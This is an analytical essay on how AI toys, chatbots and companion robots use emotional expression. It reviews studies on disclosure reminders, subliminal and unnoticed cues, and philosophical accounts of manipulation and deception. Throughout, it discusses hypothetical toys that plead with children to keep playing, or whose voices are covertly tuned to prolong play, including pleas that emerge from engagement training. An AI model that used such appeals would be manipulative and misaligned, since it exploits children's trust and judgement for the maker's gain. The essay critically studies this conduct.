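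Explanations of a robot could also have less effect on younger children. In *The Minds That Matter*, Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi (2025) showed 287 children aged 6 to 9 robots that looked identical but were described as having different mental capacities. The descriptions changed how children judged the robots, but this effect emerged only between the ages of 7 and 8 and then grew. Some AI toys are made for 3-year-olds, who are younger than any child in the study.

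### Reminders that a chatbot is not human

The evidence on teenagers concerns chatbots. In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) showed 284 American parents and their children aged 11 to 15 two written conversations about a student whose ideas had been ignored by classmates. One chatbot was warm and personal ("I've got your back no matter what happens"). The other gave similar advice in a neutral tone and mentioned that AI doesn't experience feelings.

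Among young people who preferred one chatbot or liked both equally, 67% preferred the warm one and 14% the neutral one. Among parents, 53% preferred the warm one and 29% the neutral one. The young people rated the warm chatbot higher on emotional closeness (3.62 against 2.83 out of 5) and trust (3.95 against 3.64), but the difference in helpfulness ratings could be due to chance. Those who preferred the warm chatbot had poorer family relationships and more anxiety than those who preferred the neutral one, so the warm style appealed most to those who might come to depend on it.

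These results are weak evidence about the effect of disclosure. The neutral chatbot stated only once that AI has no feelings, and also avoided "I", praise and promises. Any of these could explain the difference. Kim and colleagues also asked for reactions to a transcript, which may differ from how a teenager feels after weeks of conversation. A chatbot that was warm but honest about its lack of feelings would be a more useful comparison.

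Some laws now require chatbots to remind users regularly that they aren't human. Celeste Campos-Castillo, a media researcher at Michigan State University, told Higley (2026), in *Ask the expert*, that there is no clear evidence that such reminders prevent attachment. Several studies show that people who feel connected to a chatbot already know what it is. Campos-Castillo and Linnea Laestadius of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee argue that reminders could also do harm, in three ways:

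- People confide in chatbots partly because they expect a machine not to judge them. A reminder could encourage them to share more, and sharing intimate details strengthens attachment.
- A reminder may sadden people who get real comfort from a companion and already regret that it is artificial.
- For someone with nobody else to turn to, it may increase the risk of suicidal thoughts, including the idea of "joining" the chatbot in its own reality.

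This argument draws on related research, not a trial comparing users who got reminders with users who didn't. The first step is open to doubt. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) reports an experiment in which people shared more, and felt more supported, when they believed the chatbot was a person. This suggests that learning the truth makes people share less, but the experiment compared people with different beliefs, and a reminder goes to someone who already knows they are talking to a chatbot. The third harm is the most serious and has the least evidence. Campos-Castillo mentions two teenagers who died after regularly talking to chatbots and had written about "shifting" to another reality, but says it is unclear what role the chatbots played. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even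 harmful*, the two researchers still think reminders can be useful in some contexts if the wording and timing are right.

### Is disclosure enough?

The best argument for relying on disclosure is that it corrects false beliefs and leaves people free to enjoy the product. Adults cry at films without being deceived, and an 88-year-old who knows what ElliQ is can decide for himself whether he likes its company. The 2020 experiment with NAO suggests that children can also enjoy a robot without being deceived. The children stopped thinking that the robot had feelings and became a little more careful about trusting it, including with secrets. They still enjoyed being with it, so parents seem to have little reason to object.

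The case against this approach is that knowing the truth about an expression may not weaken its effect. The women who scolded Kismet knew that they were talking to a robot head in a laboratory, and some still felt guilty when its face fell. People may also pay little attention to a disclosure when something else is more engaging. In *Here's looking at you, robot* (2023), people who discussed a moral decision with a robot concentrated on its gaze and speech, and cues meant to make it transparent were unrelated to how much they trusted it. And if a company adds a disclosure but keeps training its chatbot for engagement, the training will favour whatever keeps people engaged despite the disclosure.

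The case for disclosure to adults is strong if the disclosure covers the purpose of an expression as well as its source. A lonely subscriber who is told "I'm an AI" still doesn't know that the company kept the companion's tearful goodbye because it made people stay longer. Disclosure is not enough for young children, because they may not understand the purpose or be able to act on it, and the parent who could do both is often absent.

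None of these experiments included an explanation of why a maker had chosen an expression, or measured whether people found it easier to leave. A better test would use a toy that pleads at the end of play. Researchers would tell some families beforehand that the plea keeps children playing, then time how long each child takes to put the toy down.

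## Subliminal and unnoticed influence

Toy C's maker tuned the toy's goodnight voice to prolong play, and the family doesn't know. Psychologists call a stimulus subliminal if it is so brief or weak that people can't consciously perceive it even when they attend to it. The voice is audible, so it isn't subliminal in this sense, although people often use the word for this kind of influence.

Experiments on subliminal stimuli have a poor record. Fewer experiments have tested cues that people could perceive but don't notice, though a robot or voice agent could use these far more easily than subliminal stimuli.

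### Thresholds and tests of awareness

A flash of light gets easier to detect as it gets longer or brighter, but there is no exact point at which it becomes visible. Researchers therefore set the perceptual threshold by convention, often at the level that a person detects half the time. *What Is a Subliminal Technique?* (Bermúdez, Moradbakhti and colleagues, 2023) describes two thresholds. Above the "objective" threshold, a stimulus can affect behaviour. Above the "subjective" threshold, the person is also aware of having perceived it. A subliminal stimulus lies between the two.

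It is hard to show that someone was unaware of an image. In a subjective test, the researcher asks whether the person saw anything, and a cautious person who half-glimpsed a smile may say no. In an objective test, the researcher shows two faces and asks which one flashed up before. Someone who saw nothing will be right about half the time, so someone who is right 65% of the time has picked up some information, even if they insist they were guessing. If a study uses only the subjective test, its result may therefore come from people who saw a little.

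Thresholds also differ between people, so a flash that is subliminal for one child could be visible to a sibling. Each person's threshold shifts with tiredness and attention.

### A masked-priming experiment

Most subliminal experiments use masked priming, in which a hidden image (the prime) comes just before a visible one (the mask). Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger (2005), in *Unconscious Affective Reactions to Masked Happy Versus Angry Faces Influence Consumption Behavior*, tested 39 students as follows:

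1. The students rated how thirsty they were.
2. A cross appeared on a computer screen for 50 milliseconds, followed by a happy, neutral or angry face for 16 milliseconds, which is about one frame on an ordinary screen.
3. A neutral face immediately replaced it and stayed for 400 milliseconds. According to *What determines the direction of subliminal priming*, a common hypothesis is that such a mask interrupts a loop in which the brain compares what the eyes send it with stored images, and that a vivid impression depends on this loop.
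4. The students said whether the visible face was male or female, which gave them a reason to watch. They did this eight times, always with the same hidden expression.
5. They received a pitcher of a lemon-lime drink and took as much as they liked, while a hidden scale recorded the amounts. They also rated their mood, some of them before drinking and some after.
6. At the end they took an objective test of whether they could recognise the hidden faces.

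The hidden faces affected the thirsty students. The statistical model estimates that a student much thirstier than average would drink 12 millilitres after angry faces, 29 after neutral ones and 46 after happy ones, a difference of about two tablespoons between angry and happy. Students who weren't thirsty showed no reliable effect, and nobody's reported mood changed. In a second experiment with 29 students, those who rated the drink straight away were willing to pay 37 cents for a can after happy faces and 19 cents after angry ones. Those who filled in a mood questionnaire first were willing to pay about the same either way, so the effect disappeared within a few minutes.

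There are reasons to distrust the size of these effects. The 39 students were split among three expressions, so only a handful in each group can have been very thirsty. When the same students went through another round with the opposite expression, it had no effect. They averaged 51.6% on the awareness test, which could easily be chance but is also compatible with a true score of up to about 55%.

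Winkielman and Gogolushko (2018), in *Influence of Suboptimally and Optimally Presented Affective Pictures and Words*, repeated the procedure with 50 students, showing the faces for 10 milliseconds to some and 200 to others. Happy faces again led to more drinking than angry ones. This gives the original finding some support, although it comes from the same laboratory. The faces that students could see also had this effect, so a company that wanted it would not need to make the faces subliminal.

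### Vicary's cinema and its successors

The fear of subliminal selling dates from 1957, when the market researcher James Vicary said he had flashed "Drink Coca-Cola" and "Hungry? Eat Popcorn" during a film at a New Jersey cinema. He claimed that the flashes, each lasting 1/3,000 of a second, raised sales of Coke by 18% and of popcorn by almost 58%. According to Live Science's *Does subliminal messaging really work?*, the president of a psychological testing company challenged Vicary to repeat the experiment. Vicary couldn't reproduce the gains and eventually admitted that he had made up the results. Discover's *Whatever Happened to Subliminal Advertising* reports a milder confession from 1962, that the data were "too small to be meaningful", but this would also mean the experiment provided no evidence that the flashes raised sales.

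Karremans, Stroebe and Claus revived the idea in 2006 with controlled experiments. They flashed the brand name "Lipton Ice" 25 times, for 23 milliseconds each, while people did a visual task. A comparison group was shown the meaningless string "Npeic Tol" instead. Thirsty people shown the brand name were more likely to choose Lipton Ice over a mineral water, but people who weren't thirsty were unaffected. In a second experiment, the researchers made half the participants thirsty with a salty sweet and found the same pattern.

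Bermeitinger, Goelz and colleagues (2009), in *The hidden persuaders break into the tired brain*, point out a weakness in how Karremans and colleagues checked awareness. Some people can identify words shown for only 17 milliseconds, and the earlier study had asked separate participants to report the word. In their own, stricter version, 64 people played a computer game while the screen flashed one of two invented logos for 10 milliseconds at a time. During breaks, players could take dextrose pills from two bowls, each labelled with one of the logos. Among the 61 people analysed, tired players ate more pills from the bowl with the flashed logo than from the other. Tiredness explained about 12% of the variation in this preference. Every player also took a 50-trial objective test of awareness, and the group did no better than chance.

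Other attempts have been less successful. Smarandescu and Shimp (2015), in *Drink coca-cola, eat popcorn, and choose powerade*, found that flashing a hidden brand name influenced what thirsty people chose in a simulated store, but not when they chose 15 minutes later. Huestegge, in *Effects of subliminal brand priming on subsequent consumer choice?*, found some hints of an effect in an experiment with 230 people, but no effect in a follow-up with 146 very thirsty people.

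An older meta-analysis, cited in Replication Index's *Is Subliminal Manipulation Really the Threat?* (2026), found an average correlation of .059 between subliminal advertising and consumer choice. This is roughly the difference between 53% of one group and 47% of another choosing the product. Findings in the wider field of social priming, which mostly uses visible cues, have replicated poorly. *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, by Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues, collected 70 close replications. The effect was smaller than the original in 94% of them, and only 17% found a statistically significant effect in the original direction.

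A hidden brand message probably does little or nothing, except perhaps for people who already want that kind of product and can get it immediately. Even this may overstate the effect, since Bermúdez and colleagues cite research in which the effects of subliminal stimuli are gone after a tenth of a second. If that holds generally, it is hard to see how a logo flashed during a game could influence what people eat in the break, unless repetition makes a difference.

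Warning people about subliminal advertising seemed to protect them from it in experiments from 2013 that the British Psychological Society has described. However, the link between the warning and the choice was obvious, and nobody knows how long the protection would last.

### Infants and schoolchildren

Babies respond to some emotional cues that they probably can't consciously see. Jessen and Grossmann, in *Unconscious discrimination of social cues from eye whites in infants*, measured 7-month-olds' electrical brain activity while showing them pictures of eyes alone. The eyes were wide open or narrowed, and looked straight at the baby or to the side. Each picture lasted 50 milliseconds, which is much too short for conscious perception at that age, according to the University of Virginia's *Whites of Their Eyes*. The babies' brains responded differently depending on the expression.

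Babies can't report what they saw, so the claim that the babies were unaware depends on estimates of how long a picture must be shown before infants notice it. These estimates are far longer than those for adults. Jessen and Grossmann, in *Neural signatures of conscious and unconscious emotional face processing in human infants*, treat even 100 milliseconds as subliminal for a 7-month-old. The study also measured brain activity, not behaviour, so it doesn't show that hidden eyes would make a baby reach for a toy or hold on to it.

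A few laboratory studies have tested older children. Yang, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Unconscious and Conscious Gaze-Triggered Attentional Orienting*, showed 34 children aged 6 to 12 a simple drawn face whose pupils flickered between red and green so fast that they blended into the background. The children said they saw nothing in the eyes, and guessed the position of the pupils correctly 51% of the time. Even so, children with few autistic traits, but not those with many, found a target slightly faster when it appeared where the invisible pupils pointed. In adults, the effect was about 12 milliseconds. A shift of attention this small is relevant to theories of how the brain handles faces, but much less relevant to how long a child plays.

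*Degree and Complexity of Non-conscious Emotional Information Processing*, a review of masked priming, describes a larger study of 264 schoolchildren aged 9 to 14. A picture shown for 30 milliseconds affected how the children responded to a second, visible picture. The average effect was a third of the standard deviation across children (d = 0.33), so roughly 63% of them would show it in the expected direction. The children scored at chance on an objective awareness test, although the test had only 30 trials.

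Neither study used a toy or robot, or measured whether children kept playing, felt attached, or did what they were asked. No published experiment appears to have tested whether subliminal cues affect these outcomes in children beyond infancy.

### Cues that people could notice but don't

A talking toy can easily vary its tone of voice, even if it has no screen on which to flash a subliminal image of a face. A robot with a camera and a movable head can copy the head movements of the person in front of it. In both cases, the person sees or hears the behavior but doesn't notice its influence.

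Bailenson and Yee (2005), in *Digital Chameleons*, tested delayed mimicry on 69 people wearing virtual-reality headsets. A computer-controlled character argued for a campus security rule while either repeating the listener's head movements four seconds later or replaying those of an earlier participant. The mimicking character was more persuasive and made a better impression, and hardly anyone noticed the copying.

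Later work has weakened this finding. Hale and Hamilton (2016), in *Testing the relationship between mimicry, trust and rapport in virtual reality conversations*, had virtual characters copy people's head and body movements after one or three seconds. Mimicry increased rapport in the first study, of 50 people, but made no difference to rapport or trust in the second, a preregistered study of 40 people. Neither study measured persuasion, so the original result could still hold, but a robot maker couldn't rely on it.

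A face can also influence people through a resemblance they don't notice. In *Facial Similarity between Voters and Candidates Causes Influence*, Bailenson, Iyengar and colleagues (2008) digitally blended voters' own faces into photographs of politicians. Voters preferred unfamiliar politicians who had been made to look like them, and didn't realise that their own face was in the picture. With George W. Bush and John Kerry, a week before the 2004 presidential election, the blending influenced only independents and weak supporters of a party. In a third experiment, party and policy mattered more than resemblance. A new companion avatar is closer to the unfamiliar politician, since the user has no earlier opinion of it. Many users also give companion apps a photograph of themselves, which could be used for the same kind of blending.

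For voices, the closest experiment is Aucouturier, Johansson and colleagues' *Covert digital manipulation of vocal emotion* (2016). People read a story aloud while listening to themselves through headphones, and software gradually made their voice sound happier, sadder or more afraid. The great majority didn't notice, but their mood moved in the direction of the altered voice. The changes were large enough to hear, and other listeners recognised the altered voices as natural expressions of the intended emotions. The speakers could hear the emotion too, but most didn't know that software had added it. This doesn't show that a toy's voice would have the same effect, because people may treat their own voice as evidence of how they feel.

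In *Aligning the smiles of dating dyads causally increases attraction* (Arias-Sarah, Bedoya and colleagues, 2024), people went on speed dates by video call while software adjusted their smiles so that both partners seemed to smile either together or out of step. None of them realised their smiles were being altered, but they felt more attracted to each other when the smiles were aligned. An AI companion with an animated face could create the same alignment by smiling whenever the user did.

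All these experiments involved adults, and each was limited to a single session or set of pictures. Nobody seems to have tested whether such an effect lasts over weeks with the same companion, or how children respond.

### Do products use such cues?

Zhong, O'Neill and Hoffmann (2023), in *Regulating AI*, found no concrete evidence that AI had been used to manipulate people with subliminal techniques. Since then, no public evidence has emerged that any companion robot, AI toy or AI companion on sale shows hidden images or plays sounds too faint to hear. There is also no public evidence that any of them mimics users after a delay, blends the user's face into its own or covertly adjusts its voice to keep people talking.

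The lack of evidence is more reassuring for hidden images than for adjusted voices. An outsider with a high-speed camera or a good microphone could find a subliminal stimulus in a product, and a company that included one would take a legal risk for a very uncertain gain. Only the maker's own records would show that a voice like Toy C's had been tuned.

Zhong and colleagues suggest that AI could make subliminal techniques more effective. It could adjust the length of a flash to each person's perceptual threshold, test many hidden cues on many people, and keep the ones that worked. This is possible in principle, but testing many cues helps only if some of them have a real effect. The same trial and selection would probably achieve more with ordinary persuasion. Replication Index argues that an AI system can flatter people, build trust, create urgency, and learn which arguments appeal to a particular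 person, all without hidden cues.

### Narrow and broad definitions

Bermúdez and colleagues compare two definitions of a subliminal technique. Under the narrow definition, the technique presents a stimulus in a way that keeps the person unaware of it. Under the broad definition, which they favour, the person may perceive the stimulus but is likely to remain unaware of at least one of three things: that someone is trying to influence them, how the influence works, or what it does to their decisions, values or beliefs.

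Zhong and colleagues define subliminal techniques narrowly, as those that use stimuli below a person's threshold of perception. But their list of techniques is broader. It includes the well-known experiment in which people walked more slowly after reading words associated with old age, even though they could see the words. Later attempts to repeat the result failed. Zhong and colleagues mostly put influences that people can perceive under a separate heading, "manipulative techniques".

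| Case | What people missed | Narrow | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked faces, brand names and logos | The image itself | Yes | Yes |
| Character that copies head movements | That the movements were their own | No | Yes |
| Politician blended with the voter's face | That their own face was in the picture | Debatable | Yes |
| Altered voice in headphones | That software had changed it | No | Yes |
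| Aligned smiles on video calls | That software had changed them | No | Yes |

The blended face is a debatable case because the narrow definition doesn't settle whether the stimulus is the photograph or the resemblance. The voters saw the photograph clearly but didn't notice the resemblance, though they might have if someone had told them to look.

The argument for the broad definition is that people can try to stop acting against their own values only if they notice they are doing it. One of Bermúdez and colleagues' examples closely resembles a toy's plea at bedtime. When Uber drivers tried to log off, the app showed them how close they were to an arbitrary earnings target, with messages such as "You are $6 away from making $40". The drivers could read the message, but they may not have known that people work harder to avoid a loss than to make a gain, or that the message was designed to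 use this tendency.

An obvious objection is that the definition covers too much, especially for children. A four-year-old doesn't know how any of a toy's expressions influence behaviour, so Toy B's plea would count as subliminal even though the child hears it clearly. Bermúdez and colleagues reply that the word "technique" limits the definition to methods that predictably leave people unaware, and that a subliminal technique may still be acceptable. A designer should then ask whether it weakens people's ability to act on their own values and whether it is likely to harm anyone. The European Union's ban on subliminal techniques likewise includes a harm condition. This is a fair defence of the procedure, but it means that calling a technique "subliminal" does little more than mark it for inspection, and the later questions mostly determine whether it is acceptable.

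The child hears Toy C's voice, so the toy falls outside the narrow definition, even though the maker chose that voice because it kept children playing. Adding a tone too faint to hear would bring the toy within the definition, although the experiments give little reason to expect such a tone to affect bedtime.

Toy C clearly counts under the broad definition because the family doesn't know about the attempt, the method or the effect. Bermúdez and colleagues also mention repeatedly testing different versions to find the most influential one. The definition applies equally if the maker tuned the voice to help children fall asleep.

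## When emotional expression becomes manipulation or deception

People who object to a toy that begs a child to stay usually say that it manipulates and deceives her. Manipulation is, roughly, influence that bypasses or misuses a person's judgement. Deception is causing or sustaining a false belief. They often occur together, but either can occur without the other. A toy that asked for "one more game" all evening could manipulate a child without telling her anything false. If its clock were faulty, a toy could also deceive her about the time without manipulating her.

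Philosophers disagree about how to define manipulation more exactly. Toy B, which says it will be very sad if the child goes, is manipulative under some of their definitions but not others.

### Four accounts of manipulation

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator intentionally exploits a weakness in how someone makes decisions, and that person isn't aware of the influence and couldn't easily become aware of it. One of the paper's examples is a 2017 newspaper report that Facebook could tell from teenagers' posts and activity when they felt insecure. Facebook said it had never used this to target advertisements. If an advertiser did choose such a moment, the teenager would see an ordinary advertisement and wouldn't know why it had appeared then.

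Guilt trips are the standard counterexample to the claim that manipulation must be hidden. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, takes one from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a holiday in New York, which her father thinks is too dangerous. All weekend he tells her that he and her mother will be sick with fear, knowing that this will make her feel guilty, and she cancels the trip. Susser and colleagues suspect that the manipulator in such cases has usually tried to hide the strategy and failed, and they argue that people who recognise an influence can allow for it when they decide. But Janice's father doesn't try to hide anything, and she still cancels. Klenk adds that if manipulation had to be hidden, a car salesman's trick would stop being manipulation as soon as the customer saw through it, even though the salesman had done the same thing.

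Under this account, whether Toy B manipulates a child depends on the child. A ten-year-old who recognises the plea as a way to keep her playing isn't manipulated, even if she gives in. Her four-year-old brother hears the same words but doesn't recognise the strategy, so the influence is hidden from him.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes the philosopher Robert Noggle's 1996 account, in which manipulating someone means trying to make their beliefs, attention or emotions fall short of certain standards. Beliefs should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and emotions should fit the situation. Iago, for example, manipulates Othello by making him jealous without cause. Toy B's plea is a clear case, whether or not the child sees through it, because it invites her to feel pity or guilt about a sadness that, as far as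 anyone knows, doesn't exist.

Nagging is harder for this account to explain. A toy that asked "One more game?" twenty times could wear a child down without giving her a false belief or a misplaced emotion. In 2025 Noggle therefore proposed a broader account, in which manipulation works by getting someone to make a mistake, such as giving in to pressure against their better judgement. This covers many cases of nagging but perhaps not all, since a parent who buys a phone to end a teenager's nagging may have sensibly decided that peace is worth the money.

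A third approach defines manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. Its best example is an imaginary subliminal message that makes people buy a drink without thinking. Taken literally, the definition excludes Toy B, because the plea works through the child's reasoning. She thinks that her friend will be sad if she leaves, that she doesn't want to make a friend sad, and that she should therefore stay. A looser version, which counts any non-rational influence as manipulation, includes Toy B but also dressing up for a job interview and graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking. The Stanford Encyclopedia also describes a more promising idea from Massimo Renzo, who argues that manipulators turn a person's ability to act on reasons against her. This fits Toy B well, since the plea works best on a kind child.

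Klenk, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, looks at the manipulator's attitude instead. In his account, someone acts manipulatively if they try to get a person to do, think or feel something and don't care whether their method shows that person any reason for it. One of his examples is Zaire, an online marketer who sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly how such targeting works and why companies do it, but she still begins to doubt her decision not to have children. Klenk originally called the manipulator's attitude "carelessness". In *Rethinking Manipulation* he now prefers "indifference", because "carelessness" suggested laziness and a manipulator may plan very carefully.

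On Klenk's account, Toy B's maker acted manipulatively if it kept the plea because it prolonged play, and would have kept it whether or not it gave children a reason to stay. The child's age and what she notices don't matter. The obvious objection is that the account covers too much. A father who gets a toddler into the bath by turning it into a race also chooses a method that works instead of explaining why the child should bathe. Klenk accepts that parents often manipulate young children in his sense, and suspects that this is often permissible. If he is right, calling Toy B manipulative doesn't yet show that anything is wrong with it.

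None of these definitions covers every case. Shlomo Cohen, whose 2025 book the Stanford Encyclopedia discusses, argues that none could, because manipulation is a cluster of features that can be present to different degrees. Barnhill suggests that in practice it is often better to identify the feature that prompted the complaint and ask whether that feature is a problem. This is easy for Toy B, which appeals to a child's kindness by expressing a sadness that its maker has no good reason to believe it feels, in order to get something the maker wants.

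### Noticed and unnoticed influence

People may or may not notice an influence, and it may or may not misuse their judgement, so there are four combinations. The toy that waits longer for an answer is an invented example.

| | Respects judgement | Misuses judgement |
|---|---|---|
| **Noticed** | Toy A shows a sleepy face and explains it if anyone asks | Toy B says it will be very sad if the child goes |
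| **Unnoticed** | A toy waits a second longer for an answer, so that a child who speaks slowly can finish | Toy C says goodnight in a voice that its maker tuned to prolong play |

The longer wait influences the child to say more than she otherwise would. She probably doesn't notice this influence, but it only helps her say what she already wanted to say. In a similar example from Klenk, a patient may pay no attention to what a nurse does during an operation, but this doesn't make the nurse a manipulator.

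A version of Toy C with a voice tuned to help children fall asleep is harder to classify. It resembles a well-known proposal to put healthier food at eye level in a cafeteria. Susser and colleagues consider this plausibly manipulative, because it exploits a bias that customers aren't aware of, but they add that the benefits may justify it. The sleepy voice is easiest to defend if the parents switched it on, since that decision was theirs to make. If the maker hid it from the parents too, they have some grounds for complaint, even if they like the result.

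A maker might also defend the original Toy C on the grounds that a toy has to say goodnight in some voice, and any voice will have some effect. Defenders of the cafeteria similarly argue that some food has to be at eye level. The Stanford Encyclopedia answers with the example of a man riding a crowded subway to a job interview. He can't avoid bumping into other passengers, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. Similarly, a maker that can't avoid influencing children is still responsible for choosing the voice that keeps them up.

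### Manipulation that nobody planned

Training for engagement can turn a rare plea into a toy's usual goodbye without anyone at the company writing it or wanting it. Susser and colleagues' definition requires an intention, so it isn't clear that a plea learned in this way would count. The Stanford Encyclopedia considers a similar case, an algorithm that tries out variations of an online platform and keeps the ones that increase engagement, and describes several possible answers:

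- Manipulation doesn't require any intention or state of mind.
- Manipulation does require an intention, so the algorithm doesn't manipulate anyone.
- Technology can manipulate in a looser sense, or have "manipulation-like" effects.
- The manipulation lies in a lack of concern about how the influence works, or in the designer's failure to take enough care.

The first answer makes it hard to distinguish manipulation from accident. The second would reward a company for not finding out what its toy says. The third may be right about what "manipulation" means, but it leaves open whether anyone is at fault.

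The last answer is the most convincing, and it fits how people judge each other. Marcia Baron, a philosopher cited in the encyclopedia, argues that someone can manipulate by aiming to get another person to do something and being reckless about the means. A company that trains a toy to prolong play has that aim, and it is reckless if it sells the toy without checking how the toy gets children to stay. A company that generates a few thousand of the toy's goodbyes and removes the pleas to stay that it finds isn't reckless, even if it misses a few. If it finds the pleas and keeps them, it has chosen them and can no longer say the behaviour was unintended.

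### The argument from deception

Robots can deceive people about different things. Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal*, distinguishes three kinds of deception, which an imaginary toy could commit as follows:

- External state deception is about the world outside the robot. The toy tells a child that it is seven o'clock when it is eight.
- Superficial state deception suggests that the robot has a capacity or inner state that it lacks. The toy says that it will be sad, although it can't be.
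- Hidden state deception conceals a capacity or inner state that the robot does have. The toy closes its eyes as if asleep while its microphone continues to record.

The usual complaint about emotional toys concerns superficial states. As an argument, it has five premises:

1. The toy shows signs of feeling.
2. It has no such feeling.
3. Young children take the signs as true.
4. The maker knows this and gains by it.
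5. Gaining from a child's false belief is wrongful deception.

If all five premises are true, the maker wrongfully deceives the child. Nobody seriously disputes the first, but there are objections to each of the others.

#### Does the toy really lack feelings?

Danaher disputes the second premise. People can't inspect each other's feelings, so they judge them by behaviour. He argues that the same standard should apply to robots, so if a robot consistently behaves as though it cares about someone, that person is justified in treating the care as genuine, whatever the robot is made of. He calls this view "ethical behaviourism". The view is that behaviour is the best evidence of feelings, not that feelings are nothing more than behaviour. If he is right, superficial state deception usually isn't deception.

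Toy B does badly even by this standard. Danaher requires the behaviour to be consistent, and says that a robot that shows affection but sometimes acts against its user's interests may be a false friend. A toy that says it is fond of a child but keeps her awake when she is tired fits this description. Evidence besides behaviour is also relevant. A language model learns sad goodbyes from human writing, and the toy's maker may be able to stop them by editing a line of its instructions. This makes the toy's words very poor evidence that it feels sad, though it doesn't prove that the toy feels nothing.

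The argument doesn't need proof that the toy won't be sad. Its second premise could be just that the maker has no good reason to think it will be. Danaher himself draws on work by Alistair Isaac and Will Bridewell, who count reckless disregard for the truth as a form of deception. A maker that doesn't know whether its toy can be sad shouldn't have the toy tell a four-year-old that it will be sad.

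#### Are children only pretending?

Another objection is that children don't really believe the toy. Coeckelbergh points out in *Are emotional robots deceptive?* (2012) that nobody objects to showing young children films in which bears and rabbits talk and express emotions. His *How to describe and evaluate "deception" phenomena* (2017) compares the illusions that machines create with stage magic, which audiences can enjoy without being fooled. *Social robots, fiction, and sentimentality* similarly compares people's feelings for robot pets with their feelings for fictional characters. A child who comforts a sad toy may be playing as children always have with teddy bears.

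Sharkey and Sharkey (2020), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, reply that people who know something about robots can enjoy the performance as a trick, but very young children and people with cognitive impairments are less likely to realize it is one. They give the example of baby dolls used in dementia care, which are ordinary children's toys. Many patients come to believe that their doll is a real baby, and some try to feed it or give up their own bed so that it can sleep.

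Pretend play also differs from Toy B's plea because the child controls the story. If she pretends that her teddy is sad, she can decide that it has cheered up, but Toy B announces its own sadness and asks her for something. Films differ too, because a bear in a film doesn't ask a particular child to stay up. The objection still limits the argument, which applies only to children who believe what the toy says. How many do at each age is an empirical question.

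#### Did the maker mean to deceive anyone?

Some philosophers think that deception requires an intention. According to Sharkey and Sharkey, Tom Sorell and Heather Draper define it as the intentional creation of false beliefs, and consider it wrong in robotics only when the deceiver wants to benefit by manipulating people. By this definition the robot seal Paro is not deceptive, because its makers wanted to comfort people and never meant to convince them that it was a real seal. Coeckelbergh likewise argues that designers usually aim for natural communication with a robot, not deception.

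Sharkey and Sharkey think deception should be judged by whether someone ends up with a false belief. They point to animal camouflage. The dark form of the peppered moth became common in polluted areas because predators found it harder to see, although no moth intended to deceive them. Training a companion AI for engagement can make pleas to stay common in much the same way, because the training keeps whatever behavior makes children stay.

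The fourth premise requires only that the maker knows what children believe and gains from that belief, not that it intends to deceive them. So the objection excuses only a maker that doesn't know what they believe. A company can't claim ignorance after a consumer group has told it that its toy discourages people from leaving.

#### What if the child benefits?

The fifth premise is too broad. Shops profit from children's belief in Father Christmas, and few people call this wrongful deception. The premise needs a criterion to separate harmless cases from wrongful ones.

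Sparrow (2002), in *The March of the Robot Dogs*, takes the strictest position. He argues that people can benefit significantly from a robot pet only by deluding themselves about it, that this violates a weak duty to see the world accurately, and that it is unethical to make robots that encourage the delusion. Coeckelbergh replies that it is paternalistic for philosophers to tell people who are happy with their robots that their experience is an illusion. This is a reasonable defence of an adult's choice of companion, but it has little force for a four-year-old, whose parents have to be paternalistic. Sparrow's duty is also hard to apply at that age. Any duty to help a small child understand the world belongs to the adults around her, and perhaps also to the companies that make things for her.

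Sharkey and Sharkey judge deception by its likely effects on individuals and society. This allows them to accept some benign deceptions, and they note evidence that robot pets such as Paro can improve people's health and well-being. For children, they are worried about several possible harms:

- Children who spend too much time with a robot may get less practice in the give and take of friendship.
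- They may come to prefer a companion that always agrees with them.
- They may confide in a toy without realising that a company could use what they say to influence what they buy.

Sharkey and Sharkey concede that there is little clear evidence about long-term effects on children, partly because it would be unethical to give children only robots for company as an experiment. In research with older adults, Van Maris (2021), in *Ethical Implications of Artificial Expression of Emotion by Social Robots*, found that a robot's displays of emotion may have led to deception and attachment, but with little impact on the participants. This is some evidence against condemning all emotional robots, but it may not apply to small children or to toys that a company has trained to prolong play.

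It is easier to defend the narrower premise that it is wrong to gain from a child's false belief by using it to make her act against her own interests. Toy B does this at bedtime, when a tired child stays awake because she believes the toy will be sad. A toy that says "I love you, sleep well" may also cause a false belief, but it doesn't use the belief to make her do anything. A critic could condemn that toy only by appealing to Sparrow's duty or to evidence of long-term harm.

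A toy that says it will be sad unless the child brushes her teeth is an intermediate case. It uses her false belief that it can be sad for her own good, and many parents have tried something similar. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia explains, manipulating someone for their own benefit can still be wrong to some extent, since it would have been better to find an honest way. The toy could easily do so by reminding her to brush her teeth.

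### Whose purposes the toy serves

Danaher thinks the more serious problem is what a robot hides. He illustrates this with the play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which Cyrano writes love letters for a handsome younger man, and Roxane falls in love without knowing whose words she is reading. We should therefore ask whose interests a robot's signals serve. Toy B presents its sadness as the reason to stay, while the company wants more playing time. Even if the toy could feel sad, its plea would be misleading because it leaves out the company's interest.

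Danaher calls it betrayal when a companion robot hides something that is contrary to its user's interests. Friends and family owe each other a loyalty that a shopkeeper doesn't owe a customer, and he argues that robots sold as friends should have to meet that higher standard. He admits that his argument depends on treating such relationships as genuine, and a critic could object that a child can't have a real friendship with a toy. But a company that advertises a toy as a child's best friend is inviting her to trust the toy, and it shouldn't exploit that trust even if the friendship isn't real.

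Being noticed is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for an influence to be acceptable. The child hears Toy B's plea and it still exploits her, so a rule that only required influence to be noticeable would permit it. A rule against all unnoticed influence would forbid a toy from waiting slightly longer for her answer, which does no harm even if she never notices. Noticing matters mainly because it gives someone a chance to object, which is valuable to an adult, or to a parent in the room, but not to a four-year-old alone with a toy. Klenk also warns that if people treat concealment as the whole problem, politicians may find it easier to educate the public than to restrain the companies.

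## Emotional appeals in companion apps and toys: what tests found

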